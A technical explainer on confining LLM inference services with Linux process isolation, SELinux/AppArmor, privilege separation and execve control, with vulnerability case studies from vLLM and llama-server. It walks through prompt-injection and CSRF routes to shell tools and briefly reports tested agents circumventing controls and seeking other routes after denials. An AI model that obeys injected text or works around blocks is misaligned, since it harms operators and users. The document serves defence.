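# Confining LLM services at the process level: SELinux, AppArmor, privilege separation and control of process spawning

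## Processes, permissions and the parts of an LLM service

A large language model (LLM) service is a group of ordinary programs on a server, usually running Linux. The programs load a trained model from disk, accept requests over a network, compute the model's answers and send them back. Many services also run tools. When an answer contains a request to search the web or execute a shell command, part of the service carries it out. Confinement at the process level means that the kernel, the core of the operating system, limits what each running program may do, so that a fault in one does not give an attacker control of the whole machine.

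Linux has several layers of such limits. User accounts and file permissions are the oldest. SELinux and AppArmor came later, and each enforces a policy that an administrator sets for the system. Ubuntu enables AppArmor by default and leaves SELinux to community support, according to Ubuntu's *Privilege restriction*. Red Hat Enterprise Linux enforces an SELinux policy by default, according to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*. A program can also give up some of its own rights, for instance by installing a filter on its requests to the kernel.

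An example LLM service has four processes. The front end receives network requests and checks them. The inference worker holds the weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), uses the GPU and produces tokens, the word fragments that make up an answer. The tool broker checks each tool request and is the only process allowed to launch a tool runner, a short-lived process that executes one request under its own restrictions. Many real deployments combine two or more of these in one process, which then needs the rights of all of them.

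### Processes, users and capabilities

A process is a running program together with its memory, its open files and an identity. The kernel gives each process a numeric process ID (PID) and keeps its memory separate from that of other processes. A thread is one line of execution inside a process. Threads share the memory of their process, so confining only one thread achieves little, because the others can overwrite the data it uses.

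A process can compute in its own memory without calling the kernel. To open a file, connect to a network or start a program, it has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do something on its behalf. Almost all process-level confinement works by having the kernel check these requests and refuse some of them.

The kernel's decision depends first on who is asking. Each process carries user and group IDs, and the effective user ID is the one that usually counts. Traditional Unix knew only two kinds of process, as Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* describes: processes with effective user ID 0, called root, which bypassed every permission check, and all the rest, which did not. Since version 2.2 Linux has divided root's power into units called capabilities, which a thread can hold or lack one by one. Some of them matter directly to a model server:

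- CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE lets a process listen on network ports below 1024. A front end on the standard web port may need this and nothing else of root's.
- CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses the read, write and execute permissions on files.
- CAP_SYS_PTRACE gives access to the memory of arbitrary other processes, which here would include the prompts inside the inference worker.
- CAP_SYS_MODULE loads code into the kernel itself.

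Root's privileges are divided into capabilities so that a compromised program holding one or two of them should be able to do less harm than the same program running as root. How much less depends on which capabilities it holds. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations, from mounting filesystems to administering device drivers, that according to the manual page it could plausibly be called "the new root". An operator who grants it to a process just to clear an error message leaves that process with much of root's power.

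### Copying a process, loading a program

Linux uses separate system calls to create a process and to load a program into it. The fork call copies the calling process, so the child runs the same program with the same user IDs and open files. The clone call is more general and can also create a thread that shares its parent's memory. Neither call loads a new program. The execve call does that by replacing the program inside an existing process with another one from disk. Ubuntu's *execve* manual page calls the common phrase "executing a new process" highly misleading, because no new process is created and the PID stays the same.

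For confinement purposes, spawning means that a process starts a new program with execve or the closely related execveat, usually after a fork or clone. On success, execve discards the caller's memory and destroys all its other threads, so an inference worker that called it directly would lose its loaded weights and could no longer run inference. To run a helper program, the worker therefore forks first and lets the child call execve.

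The state that survives an execve matters at least as much for security as the state that disappears. File descriptors, the handles a process holds on open files, devices and connections, stay open unless the program has marked them close-on-exec. The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, so a child that inherits a descriptor for the weights can read them even if it could not have opened the file itself. The caller also passes a list of environment variables. Operators often keep API keys there, and a broker that copies its own environment to every tool runner also gives each one any keys it contains.

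User IDs normally stay the same across execve too. But a program file with the set-user-ID bit runs with the effective user ID of the file's owner, so execve can raise a process's privileges. The admin tool sudo gets its root powers this way. A process can also reduce its privileges before calling execve. According to the manual page, privileged background services commonly call fork, change the user ID, then call execve. A tool broker can do the same to start each runner under a less powerful account, but the broker itself must have the right to change user IDs.

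### One execve, check by check

Suppose that a process asks the kernel to execute a Python interpreter. The kernel goes through roughly these steps:

1. It follows the path to the file, and needs search permission on every directory along the way.
2. It refuses anything that is not a regular file, and any file on a filesystem that the administrator mounted with the noexec option.
3. It reads the file's permission bits. There are three sets, for the owner, the group and everyone else, and Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* gives the rule for choosing: the owner's set applies if the effective user ID matches, the group's set if a group matches, and the third set otherwise.
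4. If the bits refuse, the kernel looks for CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE. Even this has a limit, which Debian documents in its copy of the manual: the capability grants execution only if at least one of the file's three execute bits is on.
5. If the request has survived so far, the kernel calls the active security modules, such as SELinux or AppArmor. It does so once for the permission on the file and again as it opens the file.
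6. It calls the modules a further time to settle the security identity under which the new program would run.
7. It reads the file's format and loads the program. For a script, it has to open the interpreter named in the first line as well, and that file needs execute permission too.

In *exec*, a change to the kernel source, Cook (2020) sets out the order of the checks made when the kernel opens a file. His change moved the noexec test ahead of the security modules, which had been receiving requests that could never succeed. A comment in *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)*, a copy of the source code, confirms that the modules check the opening of the file before they check the new program's identity.

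The same code marks a point of no return, after which the kernel kills the process's other threads, swaps the memory and installs the new credentials. A refusal by permission bits or a security module comes before that point, so the caller receives an error code and keeps running. Blocking a spawn therefore does not by itself stop the code that attempted it, and that code may try something else.

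The calls to security modules are known as hooks, and together they form the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework. The framework dates back to March 2001, when the US National Security Agency presented SELinux. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, then outlined a general framework that he would consider accepting. Smalley, Fraser and Vance stress in *Linux Security Modules* that the framework adds no security of its own. It provides places to attach a policy, so the hooks give a machine very little protection unless a suitable module is loaded.

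The hooks are placed deep in the kernel rather than at the system call entrance mainly to avoid a race, according to *LSM Design* (Wright, 2002). At the entrance, the kernel has only a path, which may refer to a different file by the time the file is used. A hook just before the access can check the actual file that the kernel is about to use.

Wright also explains the design's most important property, that its hooks are mainly restrictive. A module can deny access that the kernel was about to grant, but it normally cannot grant access that the kernel has already denied. The developers chose this to limit the number of hooks. The kernel abandons many requests at the first error, and letting modules overrule those refusals would have required many more hooks. *Linux Security Module Framework* acknowledges that mandatory systems normally work in the opposite order. The exception to the restrictive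 design is the capability logic, which is itself built as a module and can grant access that the permission bits refuse, as in step 4.

### Discretionary and mandatory control

Steps 3 and 4 are discretionary access control (DAC), the ordinary Unix permissions, which a file's owner sets and root can override. They are called discretionary because the owner is free to change them, as is any program running under the owner's account. DAC grants access by user, not by program. In Red Hat's example, an administrator may want one application only to read a log file and another to append to it, which ordinary permissions express poorly. Giving each application its own account partly helps.

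Mandatory access control (MAC) is a system-wide policy that the kernel enforces and a process cannot relax, even as root. SELinux bases the policy on a label attached to the process, while AppArmor bases it on a profile for the program.

If a file of API keys belongs to another user and only its owner may read it, the permission bits stop a compromised worker running under an ordinary account. The same worker running as root holds CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and passes that check. At the hook, the module then looks up the worker's label or profile, finds no rule that allows the access, and refuses it. Running as root does not affect that lookup. The module's check matters even more for spawning, because on a typical system everybody has execute permission for shells and interpreters, so DAC stops almost no one from starting them.

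SELinux can confine a model server running as root only if the policy denies the server the right to turn off enforcement and the right to load kernel modules. Red Hat documents a one-line command with which root can switch SELinux from enforcing its policy to only logging violations. The command works because the administrator's session runs under a label that is allowed to make this change.

SELinux evaluates a request only if DAC has allowed it. Red Hat notes that when DAC refuses a request, no SELinux denial appears in the log, so an intruder blocked by the permission bits may leave no denial record at all.

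### What a model server needs

The everyday work of the example service requires a short list of rights.

| Step | Process | Rights it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Load the weights | Inference worker | Read the model files and the libraries that parse them |
| Open the GPU | Inference worker | Read and write the GPU's device files; send commands to the driver |
| Parse requests | Front end | Accept network connections; pass messages to the worker |
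| Generate tokens | Inference worker | Its own memory and the GPU devices already open |
| Return text | Front end | Write to a connection already open |

Nothing in the table requires execve. Some inference software does start a compiler at launch to build code for the particular GPU, so an operator has to allow that or compile the code beforehand. Once the worker is serving requests, though, any process it spawns is suspicious almost by definition.

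The model is a set of arrays and makes no system calls. The worker multiplies these arrays with the input to score every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the input and repeats. The output is text, so a command to delete every file deletes nothing unless other software acts on it.

Any service with tools includes that other software. A tool call is structured text, generated by the model, that specifies a function and its arguments for the surrounding software to execute. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for next week's weather to be documented in a spreadsheet. The software assembles a prompt with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a call to the weather tool, and the software parses the response, runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation.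 From the updated conversation, the model produces the next call, which writes the file. The loop ends when the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a limit. Tools in such systems range from a calendar query to an arbitrary shell command, so the model's output can lead almost directly to the spawning of a process.

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, and the surrounding software to the kernel. The comparison is helpful as long as one remembers that the surrounding software is an ordinary process, which the real kernel can restrict regardless of what the model writes.

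Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. A web page that the weather tool fetched could contain such text. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agent systems they examined mix trusted and untrusted data in this way. Operators often add warnings to the prompt, but these depend on the model to follow them, and later text can undo them.

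### Where trouble starts, and what is at stake

The front end and the worker both process data from untrusted senders, and a bug in either one can let a crafted request run code the sender chose. This is called in-process code execution, because the code runs inside the existing process and no new program starts. The code has everything the process already had, including its memory, open files and capabilities.

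A malicious model file can compromise the service before any user connects. Some file formats store program objects as well as arrays, and rebuilding those objects can run code that came with the file. This code runs in the inference worker when the model loads, so checks on incoming requests can't stop it. Downloaded agent extensions carry a similar risk. Pirch and colleagues cite hundreds of malicious extensions that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented in February 2026.

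Prompt injection or a plain mistake by the model can cause an unintended tool call without any bug or bad file. The broker receives a well-formed call and starts a runner, and the kernel allows the execve because its policy permits it. Forbidding execve in the inference worker would keep a parsing bug or a poisoned model file from being used to start a shell, but it would not stop this spawn, which comes from the broker, and the broker has to be able to start programs. The useful defences here are the broker's check of the call and a tight limit on what the runner can reach.

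The weights are the most obvious thing to steal, and the worker must be able to read them, so no file rule can hide them from code inside the worker. A rule can still deny that code a network connection for sending them out. The same process holds other users' prompts, since a worker commonly serves many people at once from shared memory. Credentials tend to be kept with the tools. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, for example, need API keys, account logins and local files to be useful. The host is also a target, because all four processes run on one kernel, and an intruder who gets code into that kernel can bypass every check it performs.

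## How a model's output can lead to a new process

Four things have to be true before a model's output can start a program:

1. The model emits text that asks for it.
2. Software around the model parses the text.
3. The parser, or a tool behind it, turns the text into an action.
4. The action runs with the service's rights.

An operator can break the chain by removing any one of these conditions, though some are much easier to remove than others. Inference software has also had flaws that let an outsider run code on the server regardless of what the model writes. Checking tool calls does not prevent such attacks, and only limits on the process's rights still help.

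### From text to action

No operator can be sure that a model will never emit a harmful tool call. Training and input filters make such calls less likely, but a model that reads untrusted text can follow instructions in it. *Tools*, the manual of a command-line program named LLM, warns about combining private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Anyone who can get text into such a model's input may be able to steal the data. Limits on file and network access can remove the private data or the means of sending it out, even if malicious instructions still reach the model.

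vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server. *Tool Calling*, part of its manual, illustrates the parsing step with a client that asks about the weather in San Francisco. Along with the question, the client sends a schema, a formal description of a function the model may call. The function takes a location, which can be any string, and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. A parser in the server extracts the function's name and arguments from the model's text and returns them to the client. The client's own code then looks up the name in a table of Python functions and calls the matching one.

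This example starts no program because its weather function only returns a sentence. If the table also held a function that passed its argument to a shell, the same lookup would lead to an execve call. The table usefully limits which functions the model can call, but it does not limit the arguments.

vLLM can enforce the schema during generation by ruling out every token that would violate it. It does this when the client names a particular function or sets the tool choice to "required". With the "auto" setting, the model generates freely and the parser extracts what it can from the raw text, so the arguments may be malformed or break the schema. Developers who are used to OpenAI's API may be caught out here. That API has a "strict" field that enforces the schema in auto mode too, whereas vLLM accepts the field and ignores it. A tool broker behind vLLM therefore has to validate the arguments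 itself.

Even an enforced schema helps only if it excludes harmful values. vLLM guarantees a tool call that can be parsed, "not a high-quality one". In the weather example, the schema limits an attacker to two words for the unit, but a shell tool accepts a string, so any command satisfies its schema.

Turning off tool calls prevents a model's output from starting a process through them, but it also leaves the model without tools. A client can turn them off for a single request by setting the tool choice to "none". Leaving out the server option that enables automatic tool choice does not block all tool calls, because named and required calls work without it.

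By default, vLLM parses a tool call but leaves its execution to the client, so that step can run in a separate process with its own checks. In the example service, that process is the tool broker, which can refuse a tool the user may not use, an argument outside the permitted values, or a command that no person has approved. But a call that looks ordinary and serves an attacker will pass these checks.

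The remaining option is to limit the rights with which the action runs. If a tool runner has its own account, an empty working directory and no network access, a hostile command it executes can do little damage. The kernel enforces these limits without interpreting the tool call, and they also apply to code that got in some other way.

### Tools that run commands on purpose

The most direct route to a new process is a tool whose job is to start one. llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary hardware, includes a web server called llama-server with such a tool built in. Debian's *llama-server*, a manual page from August 2026, lists eight built-in tools. Five of them search, read or change files, two return the date and other information, and exec_shell_command runs a shell command. Several options determine what the model's output can reach:

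| Option | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| --tools | Enables the listed built-in tools, or all of them | No tools |
| --agent | Enables all built-in tools and a proxy for the web interface | Off |
| --mcp-servers-config | Reads definitions of external tool servers from a file | None |
| --tools-runtime | Runs the tools in a Docker container | Tools run on the host |

The manual warns operators not to use --tools, --agent or --mcp-servers-config in untrusted environments. An operator can also enable the tools through an environment variable, so checking a running server's command line is not enough to tell whether any are enabled.

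When exec_shell_command is enabled and the other defaults are unchanged, the model emits a call that contains a command, the software parses it, and the command runs on the host as a new process under the server's user account. A single process acts as the front end, the inference worker and the tool broker, so an operator cannot stop it from executing programs without breaking exec_shell_command.

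A command that the server starts runs under the server's account and may also inherit secrets from its environment. llama-server can take its API key and an access token for the model-sharing site Hugging Face from environment variables, and the command then inherits both unless the server removes them. llama-server can also read the API key from a file, but this is not much better under ordinary Unix permissions, because the command can read any file the server can.

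The inference server mistral.rs also has a shell tool, documented in *Enable shell execution*. If the operator sets a working directory for the tool, all sessions share that directory and can see each other's files. The model could then write a file containing instructions during one user's session and read it while serving another user.

Many tools are separate programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A client can contact such a tool server over a network, or it can launch the server as a child process and exchange messages through its input and output. The launch command comes from a configuration file, so a security policy can name the exact program in advance, but anyone who can change the file can choose a different program. The model's output reaches the server after the launch, as messages, and the server may then start further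 programs, which the policy also has to cover.

A code interpreter is a tool that runs code written by the model. vLLM's *Security* describes a Python interpreter that operators can add as a demonstration tool. vLLM enables no tool servers by default. The interpreter runs the code in a Docker container but does not isolate the container's network, so the code may be able to reach internal services and, on a cloud machine, the metadata service, which often supplies credentials. vLLM's maintainers suggest considering a custom sandbox with stricter isolation for production.

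Docker also changes which process starts programs. Its background service starts the programs in a container on request, so they are not descendants of the LLM server. A rule about which programs the LLM server may execute therefore does not cover them. The operator instead has to restrict the ability to send requests to Docker. In a standard installation, that ability amounts to root access on the host.

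### A link that submitted a prompt

A flaw in llama-server's web interface shows how easily an outsider can trigger a shell tool. In *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, Corona (2026) reported in July that a link to the interface could contain a first message, which the page submitted automatically. Anyone who got a user to follow such a link could send the model a prompt in that user's session. This would only produce unwanted text if the model had no tools, but it could run a command on the server if a shell tool was enabled.

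This is cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which an outsider makes a user's browser send a request the user did not intend. An API key does not prevent this if the user has already entered it in the interface, because the browser then sends the forged request with a valid key.

Two of llama-server's defaults do not help either. The server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the user's browser may well be running on that machine. When tools are enabled, the server restricts which other websites' scripts may use it, but here the request comes from the server's own page.

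Corona lists four measures that do help:

- Disabling the web interface closes this particular entrance. Documents and web pages that the model reads can still contain injected instructions.
- Leaving the tools off means that the prompt has nothing to trigger.
- Requiring confirmation puts a person between the tool call and its execution. The interface asks before each execution by default, but a user can tell it to stop asking. Confirmation also depends on the user reading every command, which becomes less likely the more often the question appears.
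- A sandbox limits what the command can reach, even if the user has approved it by mistake.

Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, had a similar flaw. According to *CVE-2026-54007* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, versions before 0.9.6 let an outside website set the prompt and submit it in a logged-in user's session without a click. This is a serious weakness, rather than just a nuisance, if the model can use tools as well as write text.

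### A parser that executed its input

A shell tool runs commands by design, but in CVE-2025-9141, a vLLM flaw, the server unintentionally executed part of the model's output. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to 21 August 2025.

The fault was in the parser for Qwen3-Coder, a family of programming models. These models write tool calls as tagged text, so the parser receives each argument as a string and has to convert it to a number, a list or some other type. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), when the parser did not recognise the type, it passed the string to Python's eval function, which runs the string as an expression, including any function calls in it. A user who got the model to pass code as an argument could therefore run it on the server. The model could pass on this code while working correctly, because it often should copy a user's text into a tool call.

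The flaw applied only when the operator had enabled tool calling and selected the qwen3_coder parser, and the tool had a parameter whose type the schema left undefined or the parser did not recognise. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 as affected and 0.10.1.1 as the fix. It rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* gives the flaw the same score but does not call it critical, because an attacker needs valid login credentials. But vLLM now warns that its API key protects only some of the server's endpoints, and that others give access to the same inference functions without a key. If the affected versions did the same, an operator who relied on the key alone may not have had the protection that Red Hat assumed in its rating.

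The safe way to convert an argument is to read it as data. Hugging Face's *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py*, a third-party copy of a parser for these models, first tries to read lists and objects as JSON. If that fails, it uses Python's literal_eval, which accepts plain values such as numbers, strings and lists but does not call functions. If both fail, it leaves the argument as a string.

The vulnerable parser ran code from the text while parsing it, before there was a finished tool call to inspect. A broker that inspects finished calls would therefore have acted too late, as would a request for the user's approval.

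Banning execve would not have stopped the attack either, because eval runs the code inside the Python interpreter that is already running the server. The attacker does not need a shell, since Python has its own libraries for working with files and networks.

The ban is still worth having because intruders commonly start a shell as their next step. Blocking the shell stops many ready-made attacks and can alert the operator. To contain code that stays inside the process, the operator also has to restrict the files, connections and system calls available to it.

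The damage from such a flaw depends on where the parser runs. In the front end of the example service, the injected code would get access to the users' connections but no direct access to the weights. In the inference worker, it would get access to the weights and everybody's prompts. The tool broker would be a particularly bad place for the parser, because execve can't be banned completely there.

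### Code that runs without the model's help

Some flaws let an outsider run code on the server before the model has produced any tokens. One is CVE-2026-22778, in vLLM's handling of images. According to NVD, versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 responded to an invalid image with an error message that disclosed a memory address, which weakened a standard protection against memory attacks. Combined with a separate bug in an image decoder, this could allow code execution.

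Some models come with their own Python code, and vLLM's trust_remote_code setting determines whether that code runs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* explains that the files for two model types, NemotronVL and KimiK25, hardcoded this setting to true. A malicious model repository could therefore run code on the server even if the operator had explicitly forbidden it. Red Hat advises loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted repositories.

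OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes another vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-62164, in which data sent with a request could cause the server to write outside the memory reserved for it. This could crash the server and possibly allow code execution.

These flaws leave the server equally exposed however the model behaves, even if it refuses every harmful instruction, and whether or not the service has tools. The code starts inside one of the service's own processes, so a ban on execve is of limited value, as it is against eval.

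The trust_remote_code setting failed because it was a variable inside the program it was supposed to restrain, and another part of the program overrode it. The kernel enforces its rules from outside the process, but it could not easily have stopped Python from running a script from the model repository either. At the kernel level, the process is just reading a file, and the inference worker has to be allowed to read model files. A kernel policy could still have stopped the script from using the network, opening other users' files or starting new programs.

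### What it means to say that the model attempted it

When a log shows that a tool runner tried to start a program forbidden by its policy, the attempt can have several causes. The model may have followed instructions injected into a web page. It may have made a mistake, such as using a wrong path or a command meant for another system. It may also have tried to use the program to complete its assigned task. If an attacker exploited a flaw like CVE-2026-22778, the attacker's code made the attempt, and it would be false to say that the model did.

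Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps, took unsanctioned actions in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that circumvented their controls and took dangerous actions that no human had directed. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

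Both organisations had reduced the usual safeguards for their tests, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete their assigned task. Even with the agents' transcripts, it could not establish when an agent understood that its actions were real and when it took them for part of a fictional test. An operator with a single log entry is very unlikely to be able to tell.

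The kernel does not use the prompt or the model's reasoning when it checks an execve call, so it denies a forbidden call in the same way whatever caused it. This protection works even if every attempt to detect prompt injection has failed.

If the policy lets a tool runner start Python, the runner can use it to run an attacker's script as well as to process the user's spreadsheet. The kernel can't distinguish legitimate uses of a permitted program from harmful ones, so the policy has to grant each runner only the permissions its task needs.

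The cause of a tool call does affect what happens after the policy blocks it. The surrounding software usually returns the runner's error to the model as the result of the call. A model that had a path wrong may correct it and carry on. An agent pursuing a difficult goal may look for another way, and AISI describes agents that kept searching when the intended solution seemed out of reach. A policy that forbids one shell but leaves another interpreter available may stop a mistaken call but only delay an agent that is looking for another way. To tell which case occurred, an investigator needs both the conversation and the denial record, and a way to match them, such as the runner's process ID and the time.

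## Privilege separation: giving each part only the rights it needs

Privilege separation splits a service into processes, each with only the rights its task needs. If several parts of the service share one process, an intruder who takes it over gets the rights of every part.

Privilege separation builds on the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included this among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They also define a protected subsystem, whose data only its own procedures can reach, and which outsiders can call only at designated entry points. An inference worker that answers prompts but never hands out its weights would be an example. Their term "separation of privilege" sounds similar to privilege separation but means requiring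 two keys to unlock a mechanism, as when a tool call runs only after both the broker and a person have approved it.

### How OpenSSH was taken apart

The standard example of privilege separation is OpenSSH, the program through which administrators commonly log in to Linux servers. It needs root's powers for a few operations, such as signing with the server's private key or creating a terminal for a user. It also has to parse whatever strangers send over the network. When one root process did both, a parsing bug could give a stranger root. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work between a privileged process, which they call the monitor, and an unprivileged child:

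1. The monitor forks a child for each connection.
2. The child makes an empty directory the root of its file system and switches to an otherwise unused user ID. It can then no longer open the system's files.
3. The child handles all network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request over a socket.
4. The monitor checks whether it allows this request at the current stage of the login, carries it out and returns the result.
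5. After a successful login, the child hands over its state and exits. The monitor forks a new child, which takes on the user's own ID.

The list of permitted requests is short and changes as the login proceeds. After the client and server agree on encryption keys, for example, the only request the child may make is to check whether a user name is valid. If it makes any other request, the monitor terminates. The child never receives the server's private key. It sends the monitor a value to sign and gets a signature back, so an intruder who controls the child can't copy the key.

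When the child needs access to a file or device, the monitor opens it and passes the file descriptor across the socket. A tool broker could use the same method to give a runner one spreadsheet without giving it access to the directory that contains it.

After the split, about two thirds of OpenSSH's code, including libraries, ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues estimate from this that two thirds of new bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, but they assume that bugs are spread evenly through the code. The bugs they discuss are better evidence. The split would have contained the damage from several earlier flaws, including one in the compression library zlib that a review of OpenSSH's own code could not have found. It also contained the damage from a login flaw that was discovered only later and would otherwise have given unauthenticated attackers root access.

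Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH changed only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. Logins with compression took an average of 0.777 seconds, up from 0.775, a difference smaller than the measurement error. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

### Why a sandbox or an ordinary account is not enough

A sandbox restricts a process from outside, but it has to allow everything the process may legitimately need to do. Provos and colleagues point out that an outside policy cannot detect whether a user has logged in, so it has to permit the operations of logged-in users even while an attacker who has not logged in controls the process. A combined LLM server has the same problem. If it may start a shell for an approved tool call, the sandbox has to permit the shell, and an attacker can then use a parsing bug to start one without approval.

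Running the service under an ordinary account instead of root protects the rest of the machine from the service, but not the parts of the service from each other. Processes under the same account can read the same files and terminate each other. Depending on the system's settings, one may also be able to read another's memory through ptrace, the system call that debuggers use. OpenSSH prevents this by running its unprivileged child process under a separate user ID.

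Privilege separation works best alongside these other measures. Splitting a service into processes achieves very little if they all have the same rights, and different accounts, sandboxes or mandatory policies make those rights differ. Even OpenSSH's unprivileged child can open network connections on the local machine, and Provos and colleagues suggest restricting that with an outside policy.

### The rights of the four processes

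In the example service, the rights could be divided like this:

| Process | Network | Weights | GPU | Credentials | Right to spawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Accepts clients' connections | None | None | Only what it needs to check users | None |
| Inference worker | None | Read only | Read and write | None | During start-up at most |
| Tool broker | None | None | None | Keys for the tools | The tool runner's program only |
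| Tool runner | None, or the hosts its tool needs | None | None | At most one key for its call | Only if its tool runs programs |

The processes communicate through Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using the network. If a user asks the service to add next week's weather to a spreadsheet, the front end checks who the user is and passes the prompt to the worker. The front end finds a call to the weather tool in the text the worker returns, and sends the tool's name and arguments to the broker. The broker validates them and starts a runner that can reach only the weather service. A second runner, with no network access, later writes the file.

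An intruder in the worker has no network connection for sending out the weights or prompts directly. Someone who takes over the front end can see connected users' traffic and send the broker well-formed tool calls in their names. The broker can't detect this if it relies on the front end to identify users, but it can still limit the damage by refusing tools that no user may run.

The broker is the most sensitive part because it holds keys and can start programs, so it should do as little as possible. It should choose the program from a fixed table and never accept a file path or environment variables from a message.

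The broker could treat an API key as OpenSSH treats its private key, sending requests on a runner's behalf without revealing the key. But it would then need network access and have to handle replies from outside. Giving the runner a short-lived key for one service will often be simpler, even though a compromised runner can misuse it until it expires.

The front end and the worker can answer requests without starting programs, so only the broker and some runners need to spawn processes once the model is loaded. A runner that offers a shell needs to do so after the broker launches it, but one that only fetches a web page does not.

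### What real servers start, and when

vLLM already has several processes. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes an API server process, which accepts requests, turns text into tokens and loads images. An engine core process schedules the work, and one worker process per GPU loads the weights and runs the model. A typical server with four GPUs has six processes in all. The API server corresponds to the front end of the example service, while the engine core and GPU workers together do the job of the inference worker.

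The developers chose this division to separate concerns and maximise throughput, and it does not by itself limit what each process can access. When an operator starts all six processes with one command, they normally run under one account, so an intruder in the API server could open the model files as easily as a GPU worker can. The division does make privilege separation easier, because the process that handles untrusted images does not need the weights, but the operator still has to give the processes different accounts or policies.

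These processes also complicate a ban on execve. Python has several ways to create a worker process, and they differ in whether they start a program:

- The fork method copies the running interpreter and does not call execve.
- The method that Python calls spawn starts a fresh interpreter, which on Linux means a call to execve.
- The forkserver method starts one fresh interpreter as a helper, which then forks the workers.

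vLLM's *Python Multiprocessing* gives fork as the default but uses Python's spawn method when an operator starts the server with the vllm command. It also switches to that method if the program has already initialised CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs, because forking would then fail. A policy that forbids the server to execute Python from the outset would therefore prevent an ordinary vLLM server from starting its workers.

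It should be possible to forbid vLLM from starting new processes once start-up is complete. If a GPU worker dies, vLLM's *multiproc executor* logs an error, shuts down the whole group of workers and reports the failure. It does not start a replacement, so recovery requires restarting the engine, and the start-up rules can apply again then. The number of processes is predictable. With eight GPUs in four groups of two, vLLM runs four API servers, four engine cores, eight GPU workers and one coordinator, 17 in all. Python may add small helper processes, but an unexpected shell would still be easy to notice.

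Programs that use forkserver need more care because they can legitimately call execve long after start-up. According to a copy of Python's source code hosted by Chromium, Python relaunches the helper if it finds that the helper has died. An operator would have to allow this interpreter launch or choose another method.

Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, is a clearer exception. Its server loads a model in a separate runner process, which is different from a tool runner. The server needs to spawn processes during normal operation because it starts a runner when a request needs a model that is not in memory, and stops it after the model has been idle for a while. The runner comes from Ollama's own program file, so a policy can let the server execute that file without letting it start other programs, such as shells.

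In a well-divided service, only the broker and tool runners spawn processes in steady operation, but an operator has to check whether a particular server follows this rule. The best time to check is after the model has loaded and answered some requests of every type the service accepts, because some software prepares GPU code only when it first needs it.

### A server with no network and an unusual user ID

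*Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes a system that the security company Synacktiv built for confidential data. It runs the openly available model gpt-oss-120b with llama.cpp's llama-server on a single GPU. The first version deliberately has no agents or external connectors, so it needs no tool broker or tool runners.

llama-server runs in a container, a group of processes to which the kernel presents its own view of files, users and the network. Podman, the program that manages the container, runs under an ordinary host account. This is known as rootless mode. The account is named container01, has the user ID 10000 and cannot log in.

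The container has its own numbering of users, which the kernel translates into host user IDs. Senges reserved the host IDs from 100000 to 101000 for it and ran llama-server as user 1000 inside. With the chosen Podman setting, the host ID is the start of the range plus the ID in the container:

100000 + 1000 = 101000

When llama-server opens a file that belongs to the host, the kernel checks the permissions of user 101000, which is neither root nor container01. If the server's code escaped from the container without exploiting the kernel, it would still lack the rights of the account that manages the container.

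The defaults are less strict. Rootless Podman normally maps root inside the container to the account that started it, so an escaped process could use that account's files. Docker by default maps the container's root user to the host's root user.

The separate ID also lets the operator grant rights to one specific user. Senges gives user 101000 access to the socket directory and the assigned GPU without opening either to every account. Every account on the host can read the model files, but Podman mounts them read-only in the container, so an intruder in llama-server can't alter the model it will load after the next restart. An intruder who reads the weights does little harm in this case because anyone can download them, but the users' prompts are confidential.

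The container has no network connection. llama-server listens on a Unix socket, which is a file in a directory shared with the host, and ordinary file permissions determine who can connect. An attacker's code running inside llama-server could not contact an outside machine directly. It could still put stolen data into the server's answers, so an attacker who can also send requests may be able to get the data out.

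nginx, a widely used web server, acts as a proxy in front of the socket. It compares each request's method and path with a list of 11 permitted combinations. Six read information such as the server's health or the available models, and five submit text to the model. nginx rejects everything else with error 403, including any route that a future version of llama-server might add.

Senges leaves the /slots endpoint, which reports what the server is working on, off the allow-list. The endpoint used to expose users' prompts. llama.cpp's developers later secured it, and Senges also disables it in llama-server, but an allow-list without it would have protected the prompts even before anybody noticed the leak.

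nginx accepts connections only from the host itself, and remote users reach it through an SSH tunnel. This means that SSH decides who may connect from outside. It does not control programs already running on the host, which can connect to nginx's local port under any account unless another rule stops them. The permissions on the Unix socket don't help here, because nginx makes the connection to the socket on their behalf.

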